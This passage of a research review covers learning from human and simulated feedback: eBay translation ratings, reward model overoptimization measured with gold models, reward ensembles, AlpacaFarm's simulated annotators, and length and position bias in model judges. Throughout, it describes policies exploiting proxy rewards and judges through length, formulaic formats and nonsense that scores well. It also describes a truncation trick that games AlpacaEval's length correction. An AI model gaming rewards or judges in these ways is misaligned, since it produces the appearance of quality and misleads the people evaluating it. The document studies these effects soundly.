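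Three bilingual experts then rated 1,000 of the titles. They barely agreed with each other (Fleiss' κ of 0.12), and their average ratings had almost no correlation with the users' (-0.05). One title about bean plants averaged 1.0 stars from users and 4.66 from experts. Another three annotators said whether they agreed with each of 2,000 user ratings. A majority of them agreed with only 42% of the ratings, mostly high ones.

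Kreutzer and colleagues note that factors other than translation quality could have influenced the star ratings, including the product, its picture and the user's satisfaction with the purchase. Some users may have given false ratings on purpose, and eBay had not told users what each number of stars meant. The researchers also couldn't correct for harsh or generous users because they had only the average rating for each title (Kreutzer, 2020, *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation*).

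They next trained a reward estimator (a reward model) to predict the stars from the English title and its translation. Its predictions correlated at only 0.12 with the actual stars, compared with 0.88 for the same kind of estimator trained on a similar number of simulated BLEU ratings. In her thesis, Kreutzer damaged some translations to test what the star-trained estimator had learned. Putting the words in random order cut BLEU from 28.4 to 4.9, but the estimated rating fell by only 0.6 points, from 53.9. When she deleted the translations, the estimated rating for the empty output was still 28.9.

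The researchers used two methods to adapt a translation system that had not been trained on product titles. The first makes logged translations with above-average ratings more likely and the others less likely. The second also uses the reward estimator to score translations that aren't in the log. To check whether the ratings mattered, the researchers repeated the first method with the ratings shuffled among the translations. They also repeated the experiments in simulation, using BLEU scores instead of star ratings. The table shows BLEU on a test set of 1,000 titles.

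| Training | Simulated ratings | Star ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| Logged ratings | 30.2 | 28.2 |
| Logged ratings, shuffled | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| Logged ratings and reward estimator | 31.1 | 28.4 |

Both methods worked with simulated ratings, and shuffling those ratings removed the benefit. The real star ratings were no better than shuffled ones. The reward estimator didn't help, even though the system trained with it scored 1.5 points higher on the estimator's own scale.

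When Kreutzer and colleagues trained the system to treat only the five-star translations as correct references, BLEU jumped to 34.4. A random selection of the same size gave 34.2, and using all the logged translations gave 34.5, with no significant difference between the three. The system was learning from eBay's existing translations, which were much better than its own, and the stars contributed nothing. Without the random selection as a control, the gain could have been mistaken for a success of user feedback.

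Similar doubts have arisen about simulated rewards. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that BLEU rose about as much when every output received a reward of 1 as when BLEU itself was the reward. If that were generally true, we could learn little from experiments with simulated ratings about learning from ratings of any kind. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), however, reports that a constant reward gained only 0.09 BLEU on average in adapting a system to a new subject area. The shuffled simulation on eBay titles also suggests that informative rewards matter.

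### Feedback from searches

A different kind of feedback from eBay did help. When a shopper searches in Spanish, eBay translates the query into English, finds matching products and translates their titles into Spanish. Kreutzer and colleagues collected about 164,000 cases in which the shopper clicked on a translated title, and rewarded each word in the title that also appeared in the query. One shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title that used "cerradura", another word for a lock, so the translation got credit for "bicicleta" but not for "cerradura". The researchers combined this reward with ordinary training on the logged translations to keep the system from learning to write only query words.

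The share of query words that appeared in the translated titles rose from 46% to 68%, compared with 63% after training on the same logs without the reward. BLEU rose to 34.5, but nearly all of that gain came from the logged translations, and Kreutzer's thesis reports that the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The feedback mainly improved what it directly rewarded, which may still be valuable to a shopping site. A query is more like a fragment of a reference translation than a rating, since it contains the words a Spanish speaker chose for the product. Shoppers have reason to choose those words carefully, because a bad query won't find what they want.

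### Ratings from recruited raters

After the eBay result, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tried to collect better ratings. They chose 400 German sentences from TED talks for which two systems had produced translations similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen university students fluent in both languages rated the 800 translations from one to five, and another 14 compared them in pairs. The raters saw the German original but no reference translation, much like real users.

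Even these raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's α, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.23 for the five-point ratings and 0.24 for the pairwise choices. Comparisons were no more reliable between raters in this study, although they are supposed to be easier for people than ratings. Adjusting for each person's tendency to rate high or low raised the five-point figure to 0.28, and keeping only the eight most self-consistent raters raised it to 0.51. Pairwise choices have no equivalent adjustment.

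The researchers then trained a translation system in several ways, using either the human ratings or simulated ratings computed with BLEU for the same 800 translations. Before this training, the system had a BLEU score of 27.0.

| Source of reward | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the 800 translations, used directly | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward estimator trained on pairwise choices | 27.8 | 27.8 |
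| Reward estimator trained on five-point ratings | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| Unlimited scores for new translations, computed with GLEU, a variant of BLEU | 32.5 | n/a |

With the same number of labels, the simulation predicted the human results almost exactly and ranked the three ways of using the labels correctly. The result with unlimited simulated reward, the setup in many earlier experiments, was far too optimistic. Replacing BLEU with people in the best five-point condition lowered the score by 0.1 points, while having ratings for only 800 translations lowered it by more than four.

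The close match is partly due to how the estimators were trained. Eight hundred translations are too few to train a reward estimator, so Kreutzer and colleagues added 90,000 others with BLEU scores and drew each training batch from these with a probability of 80%. Both the "human" and the simulated estimator therefore learned mostly from BLEU. The study doesn't include an estimator trained on the additional data alone, so we can't tell how much the human ratings added.

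The first row of the table avoids this problem because it uses no estimator. But the gain there is only half a point, and the researchers didn't repeat the experiment with shuffled ratings. Half of the 800 translations came from a system already adapted to TED talks, so exposure to better translations could explain some of the gain, as it did in the eBay experiment.

### Noisy ratings and invalid ones

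Why did the simulations give no warning of what happened on eBay? Suppose that a user's rating is

r = a + b × q + e,

where q is the true quality of the translation, a and b are constants, and e is random error that averages zero. A rating is noisy if e tends to be large. It is invalid, as a measure of translation quality, if b is zero, because then it measures something else or nothing at all. The variance distortion in Nguyen and colleagues' simulation fixes a at 0 and b at 1, and changes only the size of e. However noisy the ratings become, they remain centered on the true quality.

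More data can help a system learn about quality from noisy ratings, but not from invalid ones. Suppose two translations have true scores of 60 and 40. By Nguyen and colleagues' formula for human raters, a single rating of each puts the better one ahead about 71% of the time, and the average of ten ratings does so about 96% of the time. If b is zero, the figure is 50% for any number of ratings. Training on many different translations has a similar averaging effect, so a system can learn from very noisy ratings if it has enough of them.

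The other two distortions don't threaten validity either. Rounding can make two translations tie, and skew can bring their scores closer together, but neither ranks the worse one higher. The data behind the variance formula also came from Mechanical Turk workers who were likely to give valid ratings, since they had a reference translation and instructions to judge whether the system's version conveyed the same meaning. eBay's shoppers had neither, and their stars were much closer to the shuffled simulation, which also ended at a BLEU of 28.2. But the researchers would have had to examine the stars first to know that this was the right simulation.

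Looking back in 2020, Kreutzer and colleagues attribute the failure to noise so severe that it may have prevented learning completely. The 2018 paper also mentions low validity, which seems to be the better explanation, and a rough calculation supports it. If we treat the experts' κ of 0.12 as the reliability of one person's rating, the average of three experts should correlate with true quality at about 0.54, and the rating of one equally unreliable user at about 0.35. Users and experts judging the same thing would then correlate at about 0.19 (0.54 × 0.35). With 1,000 titles, chance is very unlikely to lower the observed correlation to -0.05. Users could still have been judging quality if they were far less reliable than the experts. We can't rule this out from the averaged data, which don't show whether two users agreed about the same title.

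### Other explanations for the eBay result

Nguyen and colleagues' system could try a new translation and have it scored, whereas the eBay system had to learn from a fixed log of another system's translations. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because a system gained 1.8 points in the simulation on eBay titles, which also used a fixed log. Kreutzer and colleagues also point to a case where a system learned from logged human feedback how to turn questions into database queries. But the simulation wasn't a perfect control, because its log contained translations by the starting system rather than by eBay's better production system, and its ratings had no noise. A log of mostly good translations, half of them with five stars, might be hard to learn from even if the ratings were valid.

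Product titles may be part of the problem too. Many are strings of keywords, such as "Universal 4in1 Dual USB Car Charger Adapter", and it isn't obvious what a fluent translation would look like. The simulated ratings show that a system can learn to translate titles from good feedback, but not that people can provide it. Even the experts, who had detailed written instructions for each number of stars, hardly agreed.

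The rating interface could explain why the stars were invalid, since it put the question next to a product that the user might love or hate. The study with recruited raters had modest success with a plainer form, but it also changed the text, the people, the instructions and the number of ratings per translation, so it doesn't show which change mattered. A direct test would ask recruited bilinguals to rate many eBay titles, then train on their ratings. The 1,000 expert-rated titles were too few for this.

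### People as labelers, BLEU as the judge

Both studies with people used BLEU to measure success. They also reported other metrics, such as TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, but these have the same basic limitation. Testing with BLEU gave the simulated ratings an advantage in the study with recruited raters, because the simulated estimator had also learned from BLEU. If the human raters preferred "struck" to "missed" in the storm example, a system that learned this from them would not score higher for it.

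This objection applies less to the eBay result, because an estimator whose scores barely change when words are scrambled is unlikely to have produced improvements that readers would see but BLEU would miss. With the recruited raters, human and simulated labels raised BLEU by similar amounts (to 28.1 and 28.2), but readers might still have preferred one system's translations. Neither translation study asked people to compare the finished systems. ROUGE can cause the same problem in summarization when it serves as both the reward and the test.

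## Overoptimisation curves measured with a gold reward model

To detect when a system has learned to exploit a metric, researchers need two scores, one for the proxy that the system maximizes and one for the true quality that the proxy stands for. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold reward model to provide the true scores and trained smaller reward models as proxies. As they optimized harder against a proxy, its score kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell. They called this overoptimization and fitted formulas to the curves. An earlier OpenAI experiment had found the same rise and fall with human judges, but the evidence for the formulas comes almost entirely from reward models.

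### The gold-model experiment

The experiment follows InstructGPT's training procedure, with a model in place of the contractors:

1. Freeze InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which serves as the gold model.
2. Have a policy write pairs of answers to the same prompts, and mark the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 of these comparisons and kept 10% for validation.
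3. Train proxy reward models on the labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. Optimize a policy against one of the proxies, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.
5. Score the resulting answers with the gold model.

Best-of-n sampling involves no further training. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the proxy scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger n means harder optimization. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy itself, so researchers need a measure of optimization that covers both methods. They use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy, π, and the initial one, π₀:

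KL = the average of log [π(y) / π₀(y)] over answers y written by π.

The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and a divergence of 3 nats means that the optimized policy is typically about 20 times as likely as the initial one to write the answers it writes. Developers also watch this number during ordinary training, because a very large value can indicate a bug, as Lambert notes. For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues calculate it directly:

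KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 0.19 for the best of two answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000.

### The two formulas

Gao and colleagues set the initial policy's average score to 0 and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score, R, followed these curves:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
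- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and between proxies. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate at which the gold score improves, and β determines how quickly the improvement slows and reverses. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), but its slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues don't expect the formula to hold near the start of training.

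In a made-up example where best-of-n sampling has α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 0.80 when d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to the best of about 147 answers. The best of ten answers scores 0.67, and the best of 60,000 scores 0.53. A developer who looked only at the proxy would generate 60,000 answers instead of ten and end up with a worse one.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the curve continued as predicted. The formula's coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, so the researchers could predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size. Larger proxies and those trained on more comparisons did better, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

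Two results were more surprising. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and so gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty, which developers subtract from the reward to keep the policy close to its starting point, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty result may depend on their training settings.

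Noise in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed around zero with equal variance. An answer with a proxy score of 2 then has an expected gold score of 1, and an answer with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 2. Harder selection still raises the expected gold score, though only half as much as the proxy score. For the gold score to fall, the proxy has to be wrong in a consistent direction about unusual answers. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after the extra words stop helping. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to biases like this.

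### The rise and fall with human judges

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had already run a version of the experiment using human judgments for both training and evaluation. They trained a reward model on human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, then used reinforcement learning to train policies against it with KL penalties of varying strength. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

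In the same paper, Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with three reward models as optimization targets. They used each one to pick the best of up to 2,048 summaries, then had people judge the winners. With ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models trained only to imitate human-written ones, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, for summaries from a model trained on human feedback.

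The human curve shows that quality can rise and then fall when people supply both the training labels and the final judgments. Stiennon and colleagues also report that labelers rated policies from best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning about equally good when the policies had the same average reward, although reinforcement learning had moved much further from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern with the gold model.

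But we can't tell from the human experiment whether the formulas are right. It used a single early reward model, and many different curves would fit the rise and fall it found. It also gives no values for α and β, because it measured how often people preferred a summary to the reference, which is a different scale from a gold score. The ROUGE comparison included reward models of two sizes, but Stiennon and colleagues didn't use it to estimate how the peak depends on size.

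Human curves can be difficult to interpret because a gap between a reward model's predictions and people's ratings isn't always due to overoptimisation. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers compared snapshots of a chat model from different stages of training. Their ratings differed from the reward model's predictions, but much of the difference arose because their conversations were very different from the prompts used for the predictions.

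### Ensembles and noisy labels

If a policy exploits the mistakes of one proxy, a natural remedy is to use several. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the average, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average:

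score = mean − λ × variance.

Suppose the five proxies give one answer scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and another answer 1.5 each. The first answer has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. But its lowest score is 1, and with λ = 0.5 the penalty reduces its score to 0, so both cautious methods choose the second answer.

The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, and the proxies had at most 1.3 billion parameters. In AlpacaFarm, simulated labels had led to overoptimization only when they were noisy. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement between people. With these labels and best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, averaging still led to overoptimization, but the two cautious methods did not. Ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75% compared with single proxies, or about 30% when the labels had no errors. In reinforcement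 learning, the cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization completely.

Flipping a quarter of the labels is a harsh test of robustness to random noise. Two annotators who each err independently on 25% of pairs would agree on only 62.5% of them, near the bottom of the 60% to 75% range that Coste and colleagues cite for real annotators. But the flips add no bias, which makes the test too easy. If annotators share a preference for long answers, all five proxies can learn it, and a penalty for disagreement among the proxies won't catch an error they all make.

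In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained ensembles of reward models on preference labels from people. The ensembles were more robust than single reward models, as Coste and colleagues had also found, but they could still be exploited because every reward model in an ensemble made similar mistakes. Chat models overused formulaic answer formats, and summarisation models wrote overly long summaries. Larger models judged the results in this study. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, models also supplied the preference labels.

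### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one: the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed.

If answer quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of j random answers is about σ√(2 log j) better than average when j is large. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and a policy that learns only from them can do no better than pick the best of those, which is where log M comes from. Picking the best of n answers also uses about log n nats, so a budget of K nats allows a choice among roughly e^K answers. The lower of these two limits determines the gain.

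The practical advice is to increase the budget K in line with log M, because a smaller budget wastes some of the data and a larger one risks overoptimization. The formula also implies that adding data raises the ceiling slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by only about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M) and recorded the peak gold score for each. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak score and one based on log M explained 99.0%, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line. The evidence that the peak grows slowly with M is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the square root. For two larger proxies trained on error-free labels, statistical tests favored √(log M) over log M. With noisy labels, 33.6% of which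 differed from the error-free ones, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

Aouad and colleagues call this a "real-world annotation setup", but the annotator was a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They generated noisy labels with the Bradley-Terry formula, which suits the proxies' training, and they leave a test with human preferences to future work. Their law describes only the height of the peak and has no term for the decline that follows, which Stiennon and colleagues observed with people.

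### Errors that the proxy and the gold model share

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their gold-model setup is that it leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what they actually want. For example, a labeler may approve of an answer that only appears good. Gao and colleagues also warn that the results might not transfer to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated with each other. Their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the formulas might not hold for more capable policies.

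The correlation matters because all the reward models had the same GPT-3 architecture and similar pretraining. Suppose this background leads them to overrate confident nonsense. The policy learns to write nonsense because the proxy rewards it, and the gold model also scores it highly, so the gold curve doesn't fall even though a human reader would mark the nonsense down. If errors like this are common, gold-model experiments underestimate overoptimization and place the peak too late.

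An example in the paper suggests that the gold model did have such blind spots, since it scored a wrong answer to a riddle above the correct one. The riddle was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy's top-scoring answer out of ten was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Its top-scoring answer out of 30,000 defined a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in, and had a gold score of 0.55.

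Eisenstein and colleagues provide more systematic evidence. They pretrained the same model from scratch several times, changing only the random seed, and built reward models from each copy. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one of them picked the best of n answers, reward models from the same pretraining run rated its choices significantly higher than reward models from other runs did. If changing the pretraining seed is enough to expose errors, human raters would probably expose more.

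The objection applies less to Coste and colleagues and to Aouad and colleagues, whose proxies and gold models came from different model families. It applies fully to *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), which used Qwen3 models throughout to study creative writing. The paper compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories, yet the gold model preferred the policy trained with the verdict-only judge in seven of eight comparisons. The gold model was itself a verdict-only judge, so Raychev and colleagues raise the possibility that it simply shared the other verdict-only judges' preferences. One of the winning policies began 94% of its stories with the same line. A different Qwen3 model preferred the verdict-only side's stories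 in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to show that either side was better, and no people judged the stories.

A gold model, like a scripted labeler, provides a known truth, and overoptimization curves are hard to measure without one. Researchers working with Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons, so when a proxy and a person disagree, either could be wrong. Precise measurements using human labels are also expensive. Measuring a win rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 comparisons, so ten curves of twenty points would take 500,000, at a dollar or more each. With a gold model, Coste and colleagues could generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts in about 700 hours on a single graphics processor.

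This justifies using gold models to study how overoptimization works and to screen remedies, but not using the peak in a gold model's score to decide when to stop training a system for people. It also doesn't explain the lack of smaller human checks. Measuring one best-of-n curve at five values of n would take 12,500 human comparisons, which many laboratories could afford.

### Recent substitutes for a human check

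As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a version of Gao and colleagues' full experiment that uses human judges. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies the effect of retraining the reward model between rounds, and uses AlpacaFarm's reward model in place of human labelers on the grounds that it is much larger than the proxies. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) includes a "non-synthetic" experiment, but uses GPT-4o in place of human judges.

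The closest thing to a human test of the best-of-n formula comes from Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. They used existing datasets in which several people had rated the same summaries, translations or stories. In most of their tests, one person's ratings served as the proxy and the average of the others' as the truth. Choi and colleagues gave more and more weight to the items that the proxy favored, and tracked the true average as the KL divergence grew. Their formula for the gain is

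A√KL + B × KL,

which is the best-of-n formula with A = α and B = −β. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the curve for the rest. For news summaries, the gain at 0.10 nats averaged 0.21 rating points, and the predictions were off by an average of 0.017 points. Without the B term they were off by 0.031.

The second term therefore helps to predict human ratings, but only very close to the starting point. Choi and colleagues limited their main tests to 0.10 nats, which is less than the 0.19 nats reached by choosing the better of two answers. Their formula is an approximation that holds for small reweightings under mild conditions, so its success in these tests is weak evidence that the same curve continues to a peak several nats away. They also trained one policy, but they scored its answers with a reward model instead of human raters.

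## Instruction-following methods developed with language models as annotators

Most experiments with gold reward models had no human check. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) checked a different kind of simulated annotator against people. They prompted language models to compare a chatbot's answers, used the labels to train and test several methods, and then repeated the experiment with crowdworkers. The two versions ranked the methods almost identically. The project also led to AlpacaEval, a leaderboard on which a model judge scores chatbots. A preference for long answers had seemed harmless in the original experiment but became a serious problem on the leaderboard.

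### Thirteen annotators and a coin toss

Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small open model, on 10,000 example answers. The model then wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, and annotators picked the better one. The human annotators were 16 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk who had agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of a 25-question test. Their work cost $300 per 1,000 comparisons.

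The simulated annotators were 13 prompts: five for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts differed in their format, in the examples they included and in how many comparisons they covered at once. One GPT-4 prompt included an instruction to prefer long answers, and another included an instruction to prefer short ones. The models sampled their verdicts at random, so the same prompt could produce different verdicts on the same pair.

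The researchers gave each training label a 25% chance of being flipped by replacing half of the labels with random ones, which match the original verdict half the time. This also cut the cost from $12 to $6 per 1,000 comparisons.

Without the random label flips, the pool of simulated annotators agreed with the majority view of three people on 65% of comparisons. A held-out person agreed with that majority on 66%, and a single GPT-4 prompt agreed with it on 68%. The flips should reduce the pool's agreement to about 57.5%. Dubois and colleagues accepted the lower agreement because they wanted to imitate people's inconsistency as well as their typical opinion.

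### What the correlation of 0.98 rests on

Each training method was run once with simulated annotators and once with people. In the simulated run, the pool of language-model annotators labeled the training data, with some labels flipped to add noise. The same pool, without the flips, then compared the trained model's answers to 805 test instructions with Davinci003's answers. In the human run, crowdworkers labeled the training data and compared the answers.

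Four of the methods learned from preferences: best-of-1,024 sampling, PPO (the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT), expert iteration and binary FeedME. Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on answers chosen by best-of-n sampling. Binary FeedME fine-tunes on the preferred answer from each pair, without a reward model. The table shows how often each system beat Davinci003, with standard errors of up to 1.8 percentage points.

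| System | Simulated annotators (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuned on 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Fine-tuned on 10,000 examples (starting model) | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Davinci001 | 24.4 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning | 11.3 | 6.5 |

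The often-quoted Spearman correlation of 0.98 (1 means an identical order) covers all ten systems. Four of them are existing models that were not trained in the experiment, and most judges could tell GPT-4 from an untuned LLaMA. The correlation is 0.94 for the other six, but two of those learned only from example answers. Both versions of the experiment put the remaining four methods, which learned from preferences, in the same order. This would happen by chance one time in 24.

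This is good evidence that the simulation can find the better of two clearly different methods, but the sample is small. Dubois and colleagues also dropped two weak methods after simulated tests, so nobody knows whether people would have rejected them too. DPO, which trains directly on preferences without a separate reward model, scored 46.8% in simulation, the same as PPO, but was not tested with human annotators.

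The simulation was less accurate about the size of the effects. Its estimate of PPO's improvement over the starting model was 10 percentage points, close to the 11 found with people. But it showed no effect from binary FeedME, which made the model six points worse when people were used. The best setting for the penalty that keeps PPO close to the starting model was also ten times as large in the human run as in the simulated one, so a developer who copied the simulated setting could have trained a much worse model.

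### Why noisy labels made the reward model easier to exploit

One experiment replaced the pool of simulated annotators with a single GPT-4 prompt that always gave the same verdict on the same pair. With human labels, harder optimization against the reward model first raised the win rate and then lowered it, as in the gold-model experiments. The noisy pool reproduced this pattern, but with GPT-4's labels the win rate never fell. A developer relying on GPT-4's labels would have concluded that optimizing harder was safe and that best-of-1,024 was much better than PPO, although people preferred PPO.

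Dubois and colleagues then used best-of-n sampling to test the variety of annotators and the random flips separately. Overoptimization appeared with the single GPT-4 prompt with flips but not with the pool of 13 annotators without flips, so most of the effect came from the flips.

Randomly flipped labels can make the true score fall because the reward model learns errors from them and, once trained, repeats those errors in every answer it scores. Independent noise in the reward model's scores can't have this effect.

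Suppose that 100 rare habits, such as ending with a proverb, each make an answer worse, and that each habit appears in five training pairs. An accurate annotator would always reject the answer with the habit. If each label has a 25% chance of being flipped, at least three of a habit's five labels will favor it about 10% of the time. The reward model may then reward about ten of the habits, and a policy that picks the best of 1,024 answers will select answers with those habits. With 500 pairs for each habit, wrong labels would almost never outnumber correct ones. Noise is therefore most dangerous where the reward model has little data, and strong optimization tends to lead to those same areas.

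The match with people is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dubois and colleagues tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% and chose 25% as the lowest that produced overoptimization. The simulation shows that noise can cause overoptimization, but not that noise was the main cause among the crowdworkers. Biases the crowdworkers shared could also have contributed.

Another explanation for the GPT-4 result is that the same prompt produced both the training labels and the evaluations of the finished models, so a policy that exploited GPT-4's preferences would have seemed to improve. When people judged a PPO model trained on GPT-4's labels, it won 50% of comparisons with Davinci003, compared with 44% for the starting model and 55% for PPO trained on human labels.

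The best PPO model trained on the noisy pool's labels won only 43% of comparisons with human judges. This was no improvement over the starting model, although simulated judges had found a ten-point gain. While the pool was a better guide to which method to use, its labels were worse for training a model meant for people.

### A shared taste for long answers

Dubois and colleagues also compared the annotators' preferences for length and lists. People preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and simulated annotators 64%. People preferred answers containing lists 69% of the time, and simulated annotators 63%. The researchers counted this as a success because it suggested that models trained in simulation would develop the same way as models trained by people.

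Copying crowdworkers' bias toward longer answers was right for simulating them, because a simulation should reproduce their faults. A simulator without that bias could have missed an important side effect of training, which is that answers get longer. Best-of-16 sampling, for example, roughly doubled the average answer from 278 characters to 570. But if the aim is to measure quality, copying the bias rewards developers for making their models long-winded.

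People and model judges can also prefer long answers at similar average rates for different reasons. People may choose long answers because they usually contain more useful information, while a model judge may respond to length itself. They would agree on most ordinary pairs, but disagree when a developer starts producing answers that are longer without being better.

AlpacaEval gave developers an incentive to make their models' answers longer. GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline's, and the model's win rate determines its place on the leaderboard. The designers had not corrected for length because people also preferred longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) concluded that developers could exploit the judge's preference in ways that probably wouldn't work on people. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons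 with its own normal answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

Their correction estimates what the judge would have preferred if the two answers had been equally long. It fits the judge's verdicts with a logistic regression:

P(model preferred) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x],

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The θ terms stand for the general quality of the model, m, and the baseline, b. ΔL is the difference in length between their answers, s is its standard deviation, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so extra words matter less when an answer is already much longer. The last term allows for the difficulty of each instruction, x. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the probabilities over all the instructions.

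Ignoring the instruction term, suppose θ_m − θ_b is −0.4, φ is 0.8, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then about 0.61, and the uncorrected win rate is 55%. Removing the length term lowers the win rate to 40%, so the model seemed better than the baseline only because its answers were longer.

With the correction, asking for concise or detailed answers changed the win rate less, with results ranging from 41.9% to 51.6%. One version of GPT-4 that gave short answers rose 20 places on the leaderboard. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's human rankings increased from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Arena voters may also favor long answers, so a ranking that agrees with theirs could still have length bias.

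Correcting the score for length created a new way to cheat. The researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left the best ones intact, which led the regression to attribute the poor results to length. This raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%, or to 12.2% after they added a safeguard.

No single correction for length bias suits every judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that three of five judges preferred answers with added filler, while Claude preferred the shorter versions and GPT-4o was almost neutral. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) audited 21 judges and found almost no length bias on MT-Bench, but notes that this result came from one set of instructions and one way of measuring length. Some developers have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that several recent reward models trained on data curated to remove the preference for long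 answers prefer short wrong answers to correct ones.

### Position bias and close comparisons

AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators often preferred whichever answer came first, so Dubois and colleagues randomized the order. On average, this keeps the bias from favoring any system in the ranking. The bias still adds noise, because information is lost whenever a verdict depends on the order of the answers.

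Such reversals are much more common when the answers are similar. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often the two orders produced inconsistent verdicts.

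| Judge | Different models (%) | Same model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 57.3 |
| People | 14.5 | 33.2 |

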